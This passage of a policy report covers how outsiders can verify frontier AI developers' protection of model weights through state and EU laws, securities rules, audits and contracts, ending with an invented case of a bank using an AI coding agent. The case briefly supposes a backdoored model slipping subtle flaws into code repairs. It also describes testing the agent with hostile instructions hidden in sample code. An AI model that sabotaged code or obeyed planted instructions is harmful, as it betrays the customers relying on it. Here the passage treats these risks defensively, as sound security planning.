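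This reply is convincing about honesty but less so about security, because none of these studies measured whether audits prevent break-ins, let alone break-ins by a state. The Gujarat plants that were slightly over the limit also show that a company may change nothing after an accurate report if it expects no penalty.

An assessor can already use this evidence to decide how much weight to give an AI audit. A pass should count for little if the developer chose the auditor, set the fee and could block the report, because those terms resemble Gujarat's old rules. An auditor's record of criticising developers can justify giving the pass more weight. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports while depending on the company for access, whereas most of Gujarat's auditors under the old rules reported the results their clients wanted.

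## Obtaining evidence by law and contract, and limiting exposure without it

Outsiders who want more evidence than a developer volunteers can rely on laws that compel disclosure or negotiate contracts that promise it. These laws and contracts currently produce descriptions and notices, but very little independent checking of how well a developer protects its model weights.

### What the laws require

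Three US states and the European Union have laws aimed at frontier developers. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
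| Securing weights | Publish practices for unreleased weights and follow them | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Adequate protection against theft |
| Reporting stolen weights | Within 15 days, but only if somebody dies or is hurt | Within 72 hours, with the same condition | Within 72 hours, with the same condition | Within five days for a serious breach, under the code |
| Outside assessment | Describe how the company uses third parties | The same | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
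| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Independent security audit required? | No | No | Partly, from 2028 | No |

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, September 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their practices for securing unreleased model weights. Each company chooses its own practices, but the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't follow them or makes a materially false statement about following them. Companies therefore risk more by breaking their promises than they did under purely voluntary policies. They also have a reason to promise little, since a framework that mentions only "appropriate controls" is almost impossible to violate.

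The incident-reporting rule has a larger gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the developer wouldn't have to tell any of the three states, because nobody had died or been hurt. An early version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required developers to report a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted California's narrower test. So a year without a reported theft is hardly more reassuring under these laws than it was before. The states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals.

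Employees may be a better source of evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for these risks who report a violation to the attorney general. An engineer in such a job could, for example, report that the company was ignoring its published rules on model weights.

New York legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But the state is also setting up an office with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and that office could later ask for more detail about security.

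Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

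The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor should find out whether they do. But a developer whose framework contains no specific commitments could pass with poor security. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and the copy of the audit report it must send to the state is redacted.

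The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, which California doesn't require of developers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that signatories must also protect buildings and guard against insiders. The duty to report a serious breach, including theft of model weights, applies even if nobody is hurt.

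The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent outside evaluators, but they test a model's capabilities rather than its protection against theft. A signatory can skip them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside security reviews are one way to gain assurance under the code, but not every signatory has to commission one.

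Only the EU's fines are large enough to affect a security budget. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

A state can also demand records, though usually only after the damage has occurred. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 as part of a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can cover logs and emails that no customer would see, but the records may never become public.

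### Federal bills and the licensing of evaluators

Congress could replace much of this state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed using the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

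Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require a comparable independent audit. That condition would have no effect if Congress overrode the state's law.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

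The argument for licensing auditors is that a regulator can revoke a licence. Without licensing, a developer can hire a friendly firm with little relevant skill, and a firm that writes a dishonest report can keep selling audits. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but leaves the developer to find one who does.

The argument against licensing auditors is that a slow licensing body would leave too few of them, as happened with audits of US defence contractors. A licence also doesn't guarantee honesty, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. A simple licence that a regulator enforces by repeating some of the tests would probably achieve more than a demanding entrance exam with no later checks.

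### What securities rules add

US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules adopted in 2023 require a publicly listed developer to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The developer can't unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can postpone the disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

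The company must also describe in its annual report how it manages material cybersecurity risks, whether it uses outside assessors, how the board oversees the work, and which managers are responsible. An assessor can use these disclosures to find out whom to question and whether an outside review exists, but the company doesn't have to publish the review's findings.

An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That test concerns the company's value, so it can give a very different result from a test of public danger. The events below are invented.

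| Event | Material to investors? | Dangerous to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals stop a developer from billing customers for three weeks | Very likely | Hardly |
| A state copies the best model of a company that sells little else | Probably | Yes |
| A state copies an equally capable model from a company that earns most of its money from advertising | Perhaps not | Just as much |
| An employee takes home an old model that can help make biological weapons | Probably not | Yes |

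The second and third thefts could do the same harm, but the advertising company might reasonably decide that its investors don't need to know. If nobody notices a theft, no company reports it under any of these rules.

Securities law also punishes misleading statements. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, after Russian hackers used its product to break into its customers' systems. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed claims that a security statement on the company's website overstated its password and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. A misleading security page could therefore make a listed developer liable, but regulators' willingness to pursue such cases may change from year to year.

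### RAND's four options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examined seven US compliance schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Gaps in security are more common where one of these is weak. The state laws have enforcement, but they let developers write their own security requirements, and only Illinois requires outside verification.

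RAND sets out four approaches for AI:

| Approach | How somebody checks | What happens to a company that fails | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests | Penalties, public disclosure or suspension of operations | High | High |
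| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Regular scans and audits by outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | The same kinds of checks, with review by a committee | Loss of the certificate, with public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Nothing | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think a government-led scheme may be justified if decision-makers believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter approaches may be justified if they don't.

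The first approach best fits the public's question, because government testers can imitate a foreign intelligence service better than a commercial firm can. It would take a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. In the meantime, some measures from the fourth approach would help, such as giving developers access to government penetration tests and staff vetting. A company can't easily buy an equivalent of either.

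### The case for and against compulsory checks

Supporters of compulsory verification argue that voluntary audits give the least information about the companies that most need checking. A developer that expects to fail can refuse an audit or insist on a veto over the report. Requiring the same checks of every company also removes the excuse that a careful company would fall behind its rivals, because they would all lose staff time.

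Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. California's SB 53 goes less far. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own practices and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. But the report concludes that California needs better ways to assess developers and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, although neither conclusion favours the companies.

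Opponents of compulsory audits make three main objections: cost, the risk of leaks, and rules that become outdated. Cost is the weakest objection. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that would have to pay for one in Illinois, and a far smaller share of the largest company's. The engineers' time is a bigger expense.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because a state agency that holds audit reports may be easier to hack than the developer. Illinois lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. Withholding most of the report from the state also reduces the risk, but makes it harder for the state to judge the audit's quality.

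It is harder to keep rules from going out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that required a particular kind of encryption, for example, could soon be outdated. Illinois avoids this problem by auditing companies against their own frameworks, but a company whose framework promises little can still pass.

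A better rule would specify an outcome. For example, it could require a developer to stop testers who use one employee's account to try to remove a dummy file from the system where it stores its model weights. This test would stay useful as the technology changed, and the rule would apply to only a handful of companies. Opponents' concerns therefore justify limiting compulsory checks to the most important claims, but not delaying them until a complete set of standards exists.

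### What a contract can add

Customers can ask for evidence that no law yet requires. What they get depends mostly on how much they spend.

| Term | What to ask for | A large bank | A small customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Inspection by the customer or an auditor it approves, at least after a serious incident | Possible, often shared with other customers | Usually only existing reports |
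| Incident notice | Notice within 24 or 72 hours of a suspected breach, including one at a supplier | Negotiable | The developer's standard terms |
| Supplier list | Every company that can reach the customer's data, with notice of changes | Yes, perhaps with a right to leave if it objects | Often a public list with email alerts |
| Test results | Scope, dates, serious findings and repairs for all recent penetration tests | A summary, or the full report in a supervised reading | A short letter, if anything |

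The definition of an incident needs the most care. Contracts often require notice only when a breach affects the customer's own data. When contractors misused access to Anthropic's restricted models in 2026, the company found that nobody had reached customer data, so such a clause wouldn't have required it to tell anyone. A customer that wants to know about stolen weights or tampering with the model it uses has to name those events in the contract.

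An audit right is also of little use to a customer that has nobody able to carry out an audit. Several banks could hire one team to do the audit and share the results, which would save the developer from repeated inspections. European banks have more leverage than most buyers because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

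A firm with ten employees can't negotiate any of this. It can read the SOC 2 report, subscribe to notices of changes to the supplier list, and choose the settings that keep the least data. It may also get better terms by buying access to the model through a cloud company it already has a contract with. But it mostly has to protect itself by controlling what data it sends.

### A bank, an AI agent and the source code

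Suppose a bank wants a developer's AI agent to find flaws in its software and propose repairs. The bank has 4,000 code repositories, the folders in which programmers keep each project. All the details are invented. The bank would be relying on at least five claims:

| Claim | Best evidence available | Strength | The bank's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders and unauthorised staff can't read our code | A SOC 2 Type II report covering this product and confidentiality; recent penetration tests | Fair | Less data: only the repositories the agent needs, with passwords removed |
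| The developer deletes our code and doesn't train on it | The contract and the account settings | Weak, because the bank can't search the developer's storage | No access to the most valuable code; stored copies encrypted with the bank's own key |
| The agent stays within its task | The bank's own tests, with hostile instructions hidden in sample code | Fair for known tricks | Narrower permissions: it can read code and propose changes, but can't approve them or reach live systems |
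| The developer would notice a breach and tell us quickly | The notice clause and the public record of incidents | Weak | The bank's own logs, short-lived credentials and a way to cut off access |
| Nobody has tampered with the model | Mostly the developer's word | Very weak | Human review, automated tests and a second supplier's model |

The bank first reduces what it shares. The agent needs 120 repositories, but 15 contain fraud-detection rules that would help a criminal. The bank withholds those 15 and shares the other 105, which are under 3 per cent of its total.

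If the bank uses its own encryption key, it can make stored copies unreadable by withdrawing the key. The key doesn't hide the code while the agent is working, because the developer's servers have to decrypt the code before the model can process it. Withdrawing the key also doesn't undo any training the developer has already done on the code.

The bank then routes all the agent's requests for code through a gateway and keeps the log. If the 105 repositories hold 60,000 files and the gateway releases at most 500 an hour, a thief with a stolen credential would need five days to copy everything. If the credential expires after an hour, the thief gets at most 500 files. An intruder inside the developer's network might receive each new credential as the agent does, so the bank should also set an alarm for file requests that don't match the work it has assigned to the agent.

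The same log partly makes up for a weakness in the fourth claim, which is that developers have sometimes taken months to discover a problem. If the bank's own records show the agent reading hundreds of unrelated files at three in the morning, the bank doesn't have to wait for the developer to notify it.

Tampering is the hardest risk to assess. A backdoored model could insert a subtle flaw into one repair in a thousand and still pass the bank's tests. The bank should therefore treat each change the model proposes as untrusted code. Suppose the bank's staff would miss 10 per cent of malicious changes and a second supplier's model would miss 30 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, only 3 per cent of malicious changes would get past both. In practice, a flaw subtle enough to fool one reviewer is more likely to fool the other, so the real figure would be higher.

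The second supplier adds a security risk as well as a fee. If the bank sent it all the code, two companies could leak it instead of one. The bank can reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit by sending only the proposed changes and a few surrounding files. A second supplier also gives the bank a replacement if the first has to shut down its service after a breach, as long as the two don't depend on the same cloud company.

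On this evidence, the bank could reasonably approve the agent for the 105 repositories and refuse it access to live systems. An independent audit of how the developer deletes customer data might justify adding some of the other 15. A good SOC 2 report wouldn't justify adding any, because the bank's main concern is that copies may exist in places the report doesn't cover.

### What the bank can't control

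None of these limits makes it harder for a foreign state to steal the model's weights. The bank can restrict what the agent reads, but it can't find a forgotten backup, protect the developer's algorithmic insights, or reduce the number of people at the developer who can copy the weights.

Cancelling the contract would protect the bank's code from a future breach at the developer, but the model's weights would be just as exposed as before. The bank could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to trust the developer with its code. A state that stole the closed model could still use it to look for flaws in the bank's software. The bank can prepare for that by repairing flaws faster, as it would for any capable attacker.

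Large customers, such as a group of banks or a government that buys AI services, can still influence the developer by refusing to renew their contracts until an independent auditor has tested how well the weights are protected. A single customer is unlikely to do this, because it would lose a useful service while most of the benefit went to people outside the contract.
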